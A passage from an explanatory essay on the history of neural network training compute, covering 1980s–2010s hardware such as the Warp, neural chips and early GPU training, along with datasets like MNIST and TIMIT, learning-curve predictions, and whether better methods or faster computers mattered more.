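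At the measured speed, the NEC machine would have taken just under a year to do AlexNet's arithmetic. The fastest computer of 1997, at 10^12 FLOP/s, would have taken about five and a half days. Two graphics cards took the same time in 2012, because they also averaged about 10^12 FLOP/s. The speed needed for AlexNet therefore existed 15 years earlier, but in machines that cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with about $1,000 for the cards.

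A small network would have left most of that speed unused. A single processor of the NEC machine reached 368 million FLOP/s, or 6 per cent of its peak, when solving 100 equations with an untuned program, and 81 per cent when solving 1,000 equations with a tuned one. LeNet-5's small layers resemble the first case more than the second. To benefit from a supercomputer, researchers would have had to build much larger networks and write special programs for them.

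### Why neural network groups did not get that time

Moravec's main explanation was money. He wrote that all the funds AI researchers had spent on computers over several decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. The few that existed went mostly to national laboratories designing nuclear weapons and to the National Security Agency for breaking codes. Even the US weather service had to use cheaper machines. The supercomputers that played chess were on loan from their makers, who were testing them before delivering them to the weapons laboratories.

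Time on such a machine was expensive even for those who could get it. Moravec's appendix lists the price of a Cray-2 in 1985 as $10 million. Spread over five years, that is about $170,000 a month, enough to employ a researcher for 20 months at the $100,000 a year Moravec assumed. An agency would have had to pay this for a single training run, when no earlier result suggested that a larger network would do better.

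A lesser reason was that many AI researchers didn't think they needed the power. Moravec attributed this view to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and to generations of students who learned it from him and others. McCarthy worked on logic and reasoning, so his opinion is weak evidence of what neural network builders wanted. Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who built neural networks, wrote in 1990 that researchers mostly simulated them on serial computers, which do one operation at a time. They wrote that the limited speed of these computers kept the networks small. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* quotes them as evidence that hardware held the field back.

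Researchers could get more computing power more cheaply by borrowing idle workstations. Moravec recalled running learning programs on a few dozen at once, for weeks at a time, while their owners were on holiday, and said many others had done the same. Thirty workstations averaging 2 million FLOP/s would do 1.1 × 10^14 operations in three weeks, six times the total for TD-Gammon 1.0. Some training runs of the early 1990s may therefore have been larger than any in the published record. Researchers could not work this way all year, because the owners complained that their computers were slow when they returned.

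Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s weren't using all the computing power they had, so lack of access to supercomputers doesn't explain why their networks were small. It explains much more from the late 1980s, because by then researchers had a method that worked better with larger networks and were already running their workstations for days.

### Machines built for the job

Some groups tried to get supercomputer speed at a lower price by building or borrowing parallel machines. They measured speed in connections per second, counting the forward and backward steps for a connection together as one, so one connection per second equals up to 6 FLOP/s.

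*Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* (Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues, 1988) compared four machines on a version of NETtalk with 60 hidden units and 13,826 connections. The last four rows below are calculated from the training runs described earlier.

| Machine | Training run | Million connections per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge 32, about as fast as a VAX | NETtalk | 0.05 |
| Convex C-1, a small supercomputer | NETtalk | 1.8 |
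| Connection Machine CM-1, 16,384 processors | NETtalk | 2.6 |
| Warp, 10 processors | NETtalk | 17 |
| Sun-4/260 | Zip-code network, 1989 | 0.04 |
| One R10000 | LeNet-5, 1998 | 1.9 |
| 40 Athlons | Neural language model, 2003 | 390 |
| Two GTX 580 cards | AlexNet, 2012 | 170,000 |

The NETtalk program gave each weight one of the Connection Machine's simple processors, so a network with fewer than 16,384 weights left most of a full 65,536-processor machine idle. On a larger network, the full machine could reach 13 million connections per second, which was slower than the Warp. The processors also communicated slowly, which later held back Moravec's robot program.

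The Warp was a chain of ten processors, called cells, each with a peak speed of 10 million FLOP/s. The US Defense Department supported its development, and General Electric sold it for about $350,000. Pomerleau and colleagues programmed it in two ways. In their first program, each cell held a tenth of the units in every layer. The cells had to store all the weights, so their memory limited the size of the network, and fetching the weights slowed them down.

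In the second program, nine cells each ran the whole network on their own ten examples. The weights passed down the chain one at a time from a larger memory of up to 39 megabytes, and each cell used a weight for all ten of its examples before the next one arrived. The tenth cell added up the changes and adjusted the weights. Dividing examples among processors is now called data parallelism, and developers of large models still use it.

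The program used the Warp very efficiently, running at an estimated 71 per cent of its peak of 100 million FLOP/s. Training on one example took 0.82 milliseconds. At the usual 6 operations per connection, that would be 101 million FLOP/s, slightly above the peak, so the program must have done less arithmetic. Leaving out the unnecessary error calculation for the first layer gives 71 million FLOP/s. The timings support this lower count, since the backward step took only a quarter longer than the forward step, while the usual rule would make it take twice as long.

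To reach this speed, the Warp changed its weights only once for every 90 examples. LeCun's group found in 1989 that changing them after every example made a network learn much faster. A machine that processes 340 times as many connections per second will therefore not always finish training 340 times sooner.

Pomerleau's group used the Warp to train an early road-following network, larger than the later ALVINN. It had 105,084 connections and made 40 passes through about 50,000 simulated images in three and a half hours:

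6 × 105,084 connections × 50,000 images × 40 passes = 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP

This count is more than seven times that of the second digit network of 1989 and half that of LeNet-5. Leaving out the unnecessary step gives 8.8 × 10^11. Epoch AI's table has no entry for the run, although Pomerleau and colleagues described runs of this size as routine. In 1988 a university group with the right machine could do work in an afternoon that would have taken a Sun-4 about two months.

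### Neural network chips

Other designers put networks directly onto chips. Intel's ETANN, introduced in 1989, stored 10,240 weights as electric charges and multiplied with analogue circuits. It could do about 2 billion multiplications and additions per second, but an outside computer had to calculate the weight changes. Bell Laboratories' ANNA chip mixed analogue and digital circuits and ran networks that had been trained elsewhere. With predecessors of LeNet-5, it read more than 1,000 characters per second, compared with about 30 on the signal processor the group had used earlier.

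CNAPS, from the Oregon company Adaptive Solutions, could also train networks. Each chip had 64 small processors that worked on 8-bit or 16-bit integers, and it could do at most 1.6 billion multiply-adds per second at 25 MHz. The market for neural networks was small, and the company later sold CNAPS boards to speed up photo editing. Intel dropped ETANN after a few years.

LeCun and colleagues thought convolutional networks were well suited to special chips because the networks have a regular structure and few weights to store. But they wrote that mainstream computers were improving so fast that such chips quickly became obsolete. Moravec had seen the same thing in robotics. He said special hardware and its compilers took about five years to become usable, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power for less money.

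The training measurements only partly support this. Ten years after the Warp, LeNet-5's processor had four times the peak speed but trained at one-ninth of the rate. General-purpose processors had caught up in peak speed, but the programs running on them used only a few per cent of it. If LeCun's group had reached 71 per cent of peak speed, as the Warp did, LeNet-5 would have trained in about two and a half hours. That was probably not achievable for a network with such small layers, but even a fifth of that efficiency would have cut the training time to half a day.

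### The first training on graphics cards

Computer game players had already paid for the development of graphics processors, so these chips avoided the problem that ended most special hardware. Drawing a picture means repeating the same arithmetic for millions of points, and computing a network layer involves the same kind of repetition. At first, programmers had to write their calculations as drawing operations. They stored weights and unit values as images and had the processor combine them as if it were colouring a scene.

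In 2005 Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard at Microsoft trained a small network on a graphics processor about three times as fast as on an ordinary processor. A year later Simard and other colleagues sped up convolutional networks for reading documents roughly fourfold. These speedups were hardly worth the effort, since new ordinary processors would have been as fast within a few years.

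Programming the cards got much easier in 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write general calculations in a version of C. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported speeds up to 70 times those of a dual-core processor. They cut the training of a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. Epoch AI lists their work at 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP. In 2010 Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland used a single card to set a record on the handwritten digits used for LeNet-5, and by 2011 the same laboratory was using four graphics processors for a run listed at 5.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

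According to OpenAI, most machine learning researchers didn't use graphics cards before 2012. Google reached AlexNet's scale without them. Its network of July 2012, listed at 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, trained for three days on 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 1,000 machines. Very few organisations had a thousand machines to spare, but two graphics cards fitted in a student's computer, so the main effect of graphics cards in 2012 was to let more people do runs of this size.

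### A modern model on the ENIAC

In 2026, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated what a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost on the ENIAC, which the US Army put into use in 1946, on Titan, a supercomputer that opened in 2012, and on Nvidia's H100 processors at present rental prices. All costs are in 2026 dollars.

| Computer | Assumed speed in use (FLOP/s) | Basis of the price | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
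|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 | $487,000 plus electricity, over 9 years | $9 × 10^21 |
| Titan, 2012 | 6.75 × 10^15 | $97 million plus electricity, over 7 years | $12 billion |
| H100, 2026 | 4.0 × 10^14 | $1.50 an hour | $105 million |

At 500 operations per second, an ENIAC running continuously for nine years would do 1.4 × 10^11 operations, slightly fewer than the second digit network of 1989 needed. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 700 trillion ENIACs running for the same nine years. This estimate covers only arithmetic, and by Moravec's figures the ENIAC had about 100 bytes of memory, too little for even a toy network.

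MIT FutureTech overstates the fall in cost from the ENIAC to Titan by a factor of a thousand. It gives the fall as 719 trillion-fold, but its totals for the two machines, $9 × 10^21 and $12 billion, differ by a factor of about 750 billion. With less rounding the factor is about 719 billion, so "trillion" is probably a mistake for "billion". The 114-fold fall from Titan to the present is correct.

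The mistake affects MIT FutureTech's conclusion that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment from 1946 to 2012. It assumes that investment grew 1.5-fold a year, or about 420 billion-fold over the 66 years. Efficiency grew 719 billion-fold, which is only 1.7 times more. MIT FutureTech also describes the efficiency gains since 2012 as minimal, but that period is much shorter. The cost of an operation fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year before 2012 and 1.4 a year afterwards.

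The growth rate for investment is also doubtful. A 1.5-fold rise each year is a doubling every 20.5 months, the same rate at which training compute grew before 2010 in Epoch AI's table. The authors seem to have used growth in compute, which already includes the effect of cheaper hardware. If so, compute per run and operations per dollar grew by nearly the same factor over those 66 years, and spending per run hardly changed. This would support their main claim, that cheaper hardware drove the growth before 2012, better than their own comparison does.

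## The training data: how much there was and whether more would have helped

A faster computer could help a neural network only if its makers had enough examples to train it on. Before the web, people had to scan, type or record nearly every example, and often label it by hand. The collections they made were small by today's standards, but by the 1980s several were too large for the networks of their time to use.

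The storage figures in the table assume one bit per dot for black-and-white images, and one byte per grey dot or character of text.

| Collection | Date | Examples | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highleyman's characters | About 1959 | 1,800 characters | 32 kilobytes |
| Brown corpus | 1964 | 1 million words | 7 megabytes |
| Toshiba's postal digits | On sale by 1973 | 10,000 digits | 2.3 megabytes |
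| ETL-9, Japanese characters | 1982 | 607,200 characters | 78 megabytes |
| Buffalo postal digits | 1989 | 9,298 digits | 2.4 megabytes |
| TIMIT, recorded speech | 1990 | 5 hours | 580 megabytes |
| MNIST training digits | 1990s | 60,000 digits | 24 megabytes |
| Canadian parliament, French text | Used in 2000 | 32 million words | About 220 megabytes |

### Characters on cards and tape

Highleyman's set consisted of 50 alphabets, each with 36 letters and digits. He chose a grid of 12 by 12 dots because a punched card has 12 rows. Each character takes up four words of memory on an IBM 7090, so the whole set would have filled less than a quarter of the machine's memory. By August 1967, other laboratories had sent him over 50 requests for copies. Nagy (2010), in *Document Systems Analysis*, calls the set the most often used ever.

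Nagy, then at IBM, proposed in 1967 that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) distribute such data. The first advertisement appeared in January 1972. Tapes written on one make of computer were hard to check on another, and one shipment between two IEEE offices had not arrived after two months. By June 1973 the IEEE had sold 60 copies of its data sets.

In 1976, a set of 32,000 printed characters from American mail cost only $262.50, and a set of 10,000 handwritten digits that Toshiba had gathered from live and experimental mail in Japan cost $115.25. The Toshiba set had more digits than LeCun's group used to train the zip-code network in 1989.

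Some organisations had far more data. In 1962, Ray Bonner at IBM worked with a million character samples, which he reduced to 27,519 distinct patterns. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, where Rosenblatt's group had built the Mark I, had 40,000 printed characters in 1968 and expected to have 150,000 soon. The US National Bureau of Standards had 300,000 hand-printed characters from 1975. ETL-9, from Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory, contained 200 handwritten samples of each of 3,036 Japanese characters.

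### Text and speech

W. Nelson Francis and Henry Kučera of Brown University compiled the Brown corpus in 1963 and 1964 from 500 samples of American texts published in 1961. The US Office of Education helped to pay for the work. According to *Background and history*, a guide from the Helsinki research unit VARIENG, typists had to key in every word, and the text filled 100,000 punched cards with 70 characters each. Typing these 7 million characters at 10,000 keystrokes an hour would take about 700 hours. The text would just have fitted on one removable pack for IBM's 2311 disk drive, which came out in 1964 and held 7.25 million bytes. In *Brown Corpus Manual*, Francis and Kucera (1979) counted more than 160 copies of the corpus in circulation.

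The Canadian parliament publishes its debates in English and French, so its translators had already done the expensive work of making a data set for machine translation. IBM used this record to train a translation system called Candide, which MIT FutureTech dates to 1988. Bengio's group later used 32 million words of French, which would have filled 3.2 million punched cards at the Brown corpus's ten words per card.

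The TIMIT speech dataset, named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, most of them Texas Instruments employees. Its five hours of sound, at 16,000 two-byte samples a second, nearly filled a CD-ROM and took up 36 times the main memory of a typical Sun-4. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, traces it to a 1986 programme of the US Defense Department. Funders had lost patience with AI's promises, and the programme's manager, Charles Wayne, wanted shared tests that would show whether speech recognition was improving. Five hours of speech was enough for that purpose, but it was not much for learning a language.

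### Digits from the mail and from NIST

In 1988 Isabelle Guyon and Wayne Hubbard of Bell Laboratories collected the digits 0 to 9 ten times from each of 12 writers, which gave the 1,200 examples in the data set *little 1200*. The ZIP-code network needed more varied handwriting, which came from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. According to Law's *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, the Postal Service collected, sorted and photographed the mail, and contractors at the State University of New York worked out how to cut each ZIP code into single digits. LeCun's group described its data as needing minimal preprocessing, but acknowledged that separating the digits was a "very difficult problem".

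Reading the digits was probably the cheap part of preparing the data. The Postal Service put the cost of counting mail by hand at $40 per thousand letters. If copying out a ZIP code had cost the same per letter, labelling 60,000 digits from 12,000 letters would have cost $480.

MNIST came from two collections of handwritten digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. NIST intended the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing, but the employees wrote much more neatly, so a network trained on their digits would have been tested on harder handwriting. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two collections. They put digits from 250 of the 500 students in the training set and digits from the other 250 in the test set, then added employees' digits to bring each set to 60,000.

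The test used only 10,000 digits, which left 50,000 labelled digits unused. Many of these came from the same students as the test digits, so training on them would have made the test less reliable, but the unused digits from employees could have been added to the training data.

### LeNet-5 with more examples

LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on sets of 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and concluded that more digits would improve its accuracy further. They then made 540,000 extra images by randomly shifting, stretching, squeezing and slanting the originals. Training still consisted of 1.2 million presentations, so each image appeared about twice instead of 20 times. The error on new digits fell from 0.95 to 0.8 per cent with almost no extra computation.

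The margin of error was about 0.1 percentage points, so this result would be weak evidence by itself. But the distorted copies also helped all four of the fully connected networks that the group tried with them:

| Network | Error with original digits | Error with distorted copies added |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 300 units | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Two hidden layers, 300 and 100 units | 3.05% | 2.5% |
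| Two hidden layers, 1,000 and 150 units | 2.95% | 2.45% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | 0.8% |

The number of errors fell by 16 to 23 per cent in every case, so in 1998 LeNet-5 was limited more by a lack of training examples than by a lack of computing time.

Later work on the same digits complicates this conclusion. In 2011 Cireşan's group trained a committee of convolutional networks on MNIST, distorting the digits differently on each pass, and reached an error rate of 0.27 per cent. By Epoch AI's figures, this took nearly 20,000 times as much compute as training LeNet-5. The group still used the original 60,000 training digits, which suggests that more compute could have partly made up for the shortage of data in 1998.

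### Predicting a large run from small ones

In the early 1990s, training one network on 60,000 digits could take three weeks. Bell Laboratories therefore wanted to know in advance which designs were worth the time. In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, proposed to estimate this from small training sets, using two equations:

error on new examples = a + b/l^α

error on training examples = a − b/l^α

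Here l is the number of training examples, and a is the error that both curves approach as the training set grows. The number b sets the size of the gap between the curves, and α, which lies between ½ and 1, sets how fast it closes. Using the same b and α in both equations is a simplification.

Adding the two errors gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b/l^α. On a chart with logarithmic scales, both results are straight lines, which are easy to extend. Suppose a network makes these errors:

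| Training examples | Error on new examples | Error on training examples | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 6% | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 3% | 8% | 2% |

The sum of the errors on the training examples and on new examples stays at 8 per cent, so a, which is half the sum, is 4 per cent. Quadrupling the number of training examples halves the difference between the two errors, so α is ½, and b works out as 1. With 60,000 examples, the predicted error on new examples is 0.04 + 1/√60,000, or 4.4 per cent. That is only 0.6 percentage points lower than with 10,000 examples, and reducing it below 4 per cent would take a different network, however much data there was.

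Cortes and colleagues tested the method on an early LeNet and a version with more feature maps. Results from training sets of up to 12,000 digits suggested that the larger network would make fewer than half as many errors as the early LeNet if both were trained on all 60,000. With the same number of passes, a run on 12,000 digits would take about four days instead of three weeks. When the group did the full run, the result was close to the prediction. They also found that α tended to be smaller for harder tasks. Halving the gap takes twice as many examples if α is 1 but four times as many if it is ½, so harder tasks tend to need a greater increase in data.

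The same equations give a rough estimate for LeNet-5. Its errors were 0.95 per cent on new digits and 0.35 per cent on training digits, so a is about 0.65 per cent. Twice as many real digits would have lowered the error on new digits to between 0.80 and 0.86 per cent. Unlimited digits would have removed about a third of the errors, and removing the rest would have required a better network or better training. The estimate uses only one pair of measurements, but it is consistent with the 0.8 per cent that the group reached by adding distorted copies of the training digits.

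### Whether data or compute ran out first

Data limited Highleyman's digit reader more than computing did. He blamed its poor results on a lack of computer resources and reliable methods, and the computer scientist Benjamin Recht has likewise written that the computing of 1959 was inadequate for the task. But each of Highleyman's 45 decision functions had 144 weights and only about 50 training digits. A weighted sum with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a good fit to the training digits is little evidence that the function would read new digits correctly.

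LeCun and colleagues later trained a classifier of the same kind, with one function for each of the 45 pairs of digits, on the 60,000 digits of MNIST. It misclassified 7.6 per cent of new digits, against 27 per cent for Highleyman's. Finer images and cleaner digits account for some of the improvement. At Highleyman's resolution, one pass through 60,000 digits would have taken a 7090 less than an hour, because training each function uses only the digits in its pair. He could have used far more data if Bell Laboratories had given him the computer time.

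More data would have helped the other single-layer machines of the 1960s less. A network with no hidden layer that learned all ten digits at once still misclassified 12 per cent of MNIST's test digits after training on 60,000 examples. The error rate of such a network soon levels off, and further examples hardly reduce it.

By the late 1980s, the relative importance of the limits on data and computing had reversed. The table shows how long the Sun workstation that trained the zip-code network would have taken to make one pass through various datasets, at the 250,000 FLOP/s it reached.

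| Training data | Network | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 postal digits | Zip-code network | 3 hours |
| 60,000 MNIST digits | LeNet-5 | 6 days |
| 5 hours of TIMIT speech | 18,000 connections, 100 steps a second | 9 days |
| 607,200 Japanese characters | The size of the zip-code network | 11 days |
| 800,000 words of the Brown corpus | Bengio's language model | 1 year |
| 32 million words of French debates | Bengio's language model | 80 years |

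Training usually takes ten passes or more. The estimate for Japanese is also too low because a network that distinguishes 3,036 characters would need many more outputs than one that reads ten digits. Only the postal digit dataset was small enough for the machine to handle. For digits, the limits on training time and data were close together, since LeCun's group had too little of either in 1989 for a network like LeNet-5.

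For text, compute was a much tighter limit than data. The Brown corpus was 36 years old when Bengio's group published its first neural language model. Training the model on that corpus required about 1.6 × 10^14 operations, or 50 years on an IBM 7090. Before that model appeared, language modellers used the available text to count word sequences.

### Games that supplied their own examples

Self-play generates its own training data, so only compute was scarce. TD-Gammon, which learned this way, was one of the two largest training runs of the 1990s for which there is a credible compute figure. The other, Schmidhuber and Heil's text predictor, needed no labels either, because the correct prediction was always the next character in the text.

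Samuel's checkers program also had an endless supply of examples in 1959, but it took fewer operations to train than Rosenblatt's largest simulation. It had 16 weights to adjust at any one time, and another thousand hours of play would probably have improved them little. An endless supply of examples led to large training runs only when the network had enough weights to use them.

### Whether large data sets needed the internet

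MIT FutureTech argues that large data sets are a product of cheap hardware. Text on the scale of the internet requires the internet, millions of people who write on it, and computers cheap enough for them to own. Scanning libraries also depends on hardware, because turning page images into text takes good character recognition, which improves with more training compute.

The argument is convincing for the data behind recent systems. AlexNet's training images came from ImageNet, a collection whose makers found candidate pictures through search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr. About 49,000 people in 167 countries, working through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, then checked the labels over several years. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 225 billion words. At the rate assumed for the Brown corpus, typing them would have taken almost 80,000 people a year.

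A shortage of data explains less about the period before 2000, when networks were too small to need very large datasets. Governments and large companies already handled enormous amounts of text and handwriting. In the last quarter of 1965, an IBM machine at the US Social Security Administration processed 1.3 million pages with 33 million lines of print. It read 16 million of those lines without rejecting a character, and the agency had a file of 150 million names that could have helped to check the results. With some clerical work, this could have become a training set of many millions of characters, but the network builders of the 1960s would have had no use for most of it.

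The Toshiba digits are a clearer case, because anyone could buy them. The IEEE had sold three copies by January 1973. If a PDP-10 of that time did arithmetic at two-thirds the speed of NETtalk's VAX, it could have trained the 1989 zip-code network on a similar number of digits in nine or ten days. The weights would have fitted in its memory, and the digits came on two reels of tape. But in 1973 the buyers had no practical method for training the network's hidden layers.

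## Whether better ideas would have made up for slow machines

Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group all looked for a practical way to train hidden layers and failed, so researchers in the 1960s lacked at least one important idea. Researchers disagree about how much this mattered. Some think most of the necessary ideas existed early and waited decades for hardware. Others think training methods stayed so poor until about 2010 that a much faster computer would have had limited use. Later experiments that ran old methods on new machines, or new methods on an old network, give rough estimates of how much faster hardware and better methods each helped.

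### The two positions

MIT FutureTech argues that hardware was the constraint. Claude Shannon described statistical text prediction in 1948, Rosenblatt discussed networks with several layers in 1962, and several people worked out versions of backpropagation before the 1980s. MIT FutureTech concedes that some key algorithms were missing, but thinks faster computers would have led to them sooner, because impressive results would have attracted researchers and money. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites two researchers with similar views. Moravec thought AI improved at the same pace as researchers' hardware, and Richard Sutton concluded in 2019 that general methods that exploit computation work best in the long run.

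MIT FutureTech quotes Widrow and Lehr on the limits of slow computers, but their *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (1990) also gives evidence that a lack of ideas held back research. Widrow's group stopped working on neural networks for about twenty years because it could not find a learning rule for networks with several adaptive layers.

Widrow's group needed a small change to MADALINE's units, which jumped from −1 to +1 at a threshold. The slope of such a step is zero everywhere else, so there is no gradient to pass back to earlier layers. In 1988 David Andes of the US Naval Weapons Center put smooth squashing functions into a later version of MADALINE, and Widrow's group recognised that the resulting rule was mathematically equivalent to backpropagation.

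Paul Werbos developed backpropagation for neural networks in 1971 and published it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it remained almost unknown. MIT FutureTech would count it as an idea that was already available, even though most network builders were in no position to use it. Slow computers don't explain this, since even those of the 1960s could have run small experiments with it.

### What was wrong with backpropagation

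Hinton, who helped to make backpropagation famous and later worked on AlexNet, reviewed its history in his 2015 lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*. By the 1990s, most machine learning researchers had given up on the method. It seemed unable to make good use of several hidden layers, except in convolutional and time-delay networks, and it worked badly in recurrent ones. Hinton thought everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions about why. His list of the real reasons has four items:

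1. The labelled data sets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers chose the initial weights in "a stupid way".
4. They used the wrong squashing function.

The first two items fit the figures for 1986 and 2012. AlexNet had 12,000 times as many training examples as the family-tree network, and its graphics cards did arithmetic more than 8 million times as fast as NETtalk's VAX. The other two are matters of method, and correcting them takes almost no extra computation.

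Initial weights and squashing functions matter because together they determine how fast the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the network. LSTM was designed to solve this problem, which Hochreiter analysed in his 1991 thesis and again in 1998 (*The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*). Larger weights don't solve it, because they push the units towards 0 or 1, where the slope of the squashing function is almost zero. A larger learning rate doesn't either, because it strengthens the influence of recent inputs as much as that of distant ones.

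In one of Hochreiter's tests, a network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence until the end. With a gap of 4 steps, a standard method succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts, after training on about a million sequences. With a gap of 10 steps, it never succeeded, even after 5 million. LSTM needed 5,040 sequences for a gap of 100 steps, so even a computer a thousand times as fast would not have made up for the lack of LSTM.

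Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, studied the same problem in layered networks. A common recipe drew each initial weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. The variance of such a weight is 1/(3n). If every layer has n units, each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the error signal by

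n × 1/(3n) × slope² = slope²/3

With the logistic function, the usual squashing function of the time, the slope is at most 0.25, so this is at most 1/48. After four layers, the typical size of the signal has fallen by a factor of about 2,300. With tanh, a squashing function that ranges from −1 to 1 and has a slope of up to 1, it falls only ninefold. Glorot and Bengio proposed a new range for the initial weights:

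±√6 / √(inputs to the layer + outputs from the layer)

When all layers are the same size, this makes the old weights 1.73 times as large, and the signal in a tanh network then keeps its size from layer to layer at the start of training. The table gives their error rates for networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| Squashing function | Initial weights | Drawn shapes | MNIST digits | Small colour photographs |
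|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Common recipe | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% |
| tanh | Common recipe | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% |
| tanh | New formula | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% |

In the shapes task, the network had to name one or two overlapping figures, with nine possible answers. Guessing would be wrong 89 per cent of the time, so the logistic network had learned very little. On the digits, the two changes together removed only a quarter of the errors. Better methods could enable a network to learn a hard task that it would otherwise have failed to learn, but most networks of the 1990s worked on easier tasks.

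A still simpler function, the rectifier, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is exactly 1 for any positive input. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al., 2011) found that with large labelled data sets, rectifier networks performed best without pre-training, a procedure that first trains the layers on unlabelled data. A rectifier needs only a comparison, so it would have suited an old computer better than the functions researchers used.

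LeCun's group had avoided some of these mistakes by 1989. It used tanh and scaled the initial weights to the number of inputs, which may be one reason convolutional networks were an exception to the general disappointment.

### Old methods on a fast computer

If slow machines were the main problem, ordinary backpropagation should have worked well once machines were fast enough. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested this on MNIST with one GTX 280 graphics card in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. Their networks were fully connected, with no convolutions or pre-training.

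| Units in each hidden layer | Weights | Hours of training | Errors on new digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 million | 23 | 0.49% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 million | 44 | 0.46% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 million | 67 | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 million | 115 | 0.35% |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 million | 108 | 0.44% |

The best network beat the previous record of 0.39 per cent, set by a more complicated method. Cireşan and colleagues reported more than 10^15 weight updates per network. At 6 operations each, that is at least 6 × 10^15 FLOP, or 2,400 times as much as LeNet-5. The graphics card trained networks 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed more than six months to train the best one. The researchers concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

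The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it combined the old method with two newer improvements. Before every pass, the program bent and stretched all 60,000 digits in a new way, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. LeCun's group had trained a similar network, with hidden layers of 1,000 and 150 units, on simpler distortions and got 2.45 per cent wrong. The smallest network in the table made only a fifth as many errors. Longer training and better distortions both contributed, but the experiment doesn't show how much each did.

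The other improvement was in the initial weights, which lay between −0.05 and 0.05, close to the ±0.055 that Glorot and Bengio's formula gives for layers of 1,000 units. Cireşan's group also used a version of tanh with a slope of 1.14 at zero. Each layer therefore multiplied the variance of the error signal by 1,000 × 0.05²/3 × 1.14², or about 1.09, so the signal hardly changed as it passed back through nine layers. A group with the same card, logistic units and badly scaled weights might well have concluded that deep networks don't work.

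But all of this was within reach in the 1990s, since the tanh function came from LeCun's 1998 article and the distortions were easy to program. Nobody had the computing time. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues also found in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011) that depth helped convolutional networks. Their error fell from 1.02 per cent with two hidden layers to 0.35 per cent with seven. They still described speed as a limiting factor.

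### New methods on the 1989 network

In 2022 Karpathy did the opposite experiment. He rebuilt the 1989 zip-code network, which trained on his laptop in about 90 seconds instead of the original three days, and then improved the training without enlarging the network. Believing the original digits were lost, he used the same number of MNIST digits, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels.

In the table, each row that starts with "plus" includes the changes in the rows above it. The last column gives the estimated training time on the original Sun workstation, based on the number of digits shown to the network.

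| Version | Training digits | Passes | Errors on new digits | Days on the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 7,291 | 23 | 5.0% | 3 |
| Rebuilt network | 7,291 | 23 | 4.1% | 3 |
| Plus a new error measure | 7,291 | 23 | 4.4% | 3 |
| Plus the AdamW step rule | 7,291 | 23 | 3.6% | 3 |
| Plus shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 2.2% | 8 |
| Plus dropout and rectifiers | 7,291 | 80 | 1.6% | 10 |
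| Rebuilt network, more digits | 50,000 | 100 | 2.7% | 89 |
| All changes, more digits | 50,000 | – | 1.25% | – |

The new error measure treats the outputs as probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right answer. AdamW adapts the step size for each weight, and the last column does not include the extra arithmetic this takes. Dropout switches off units at random during training, in this case a quarter of the units that feed the layer with the most weights.

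With the original amount of data, the new methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors. The first two changes may have contributed nothing, since chance alone moves a 4 per cent error rate by about 0.4 points on a test of 2,007 digits. The clear gains came from shifting the images by up to one pixel and from dropout, both of which make it harder for a network to memorise its training digits. Karpathy apparently judged each change on the test digits, so the final figures are probably slightly too good.

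Dropout and shifted images would have helped LeCun's group in 1989 more than a computer nine times as fast combined with seven times as many labelled digits. Training a network on 50,000 digits with the old methods would have taken three months on the group's Sun workstation, and it would still have misread more digits than one trained with the new methods for ten days on 7,291.

After that, Karpathy found no more improvements that took little extra computation. Several other modern techniques made little difference. A miniature transformer, the design behind today's large language models, did worse than the old convolutional network of the same size. He thought further progress in 1989 would have needed a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer.

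### Savings that grow with scale

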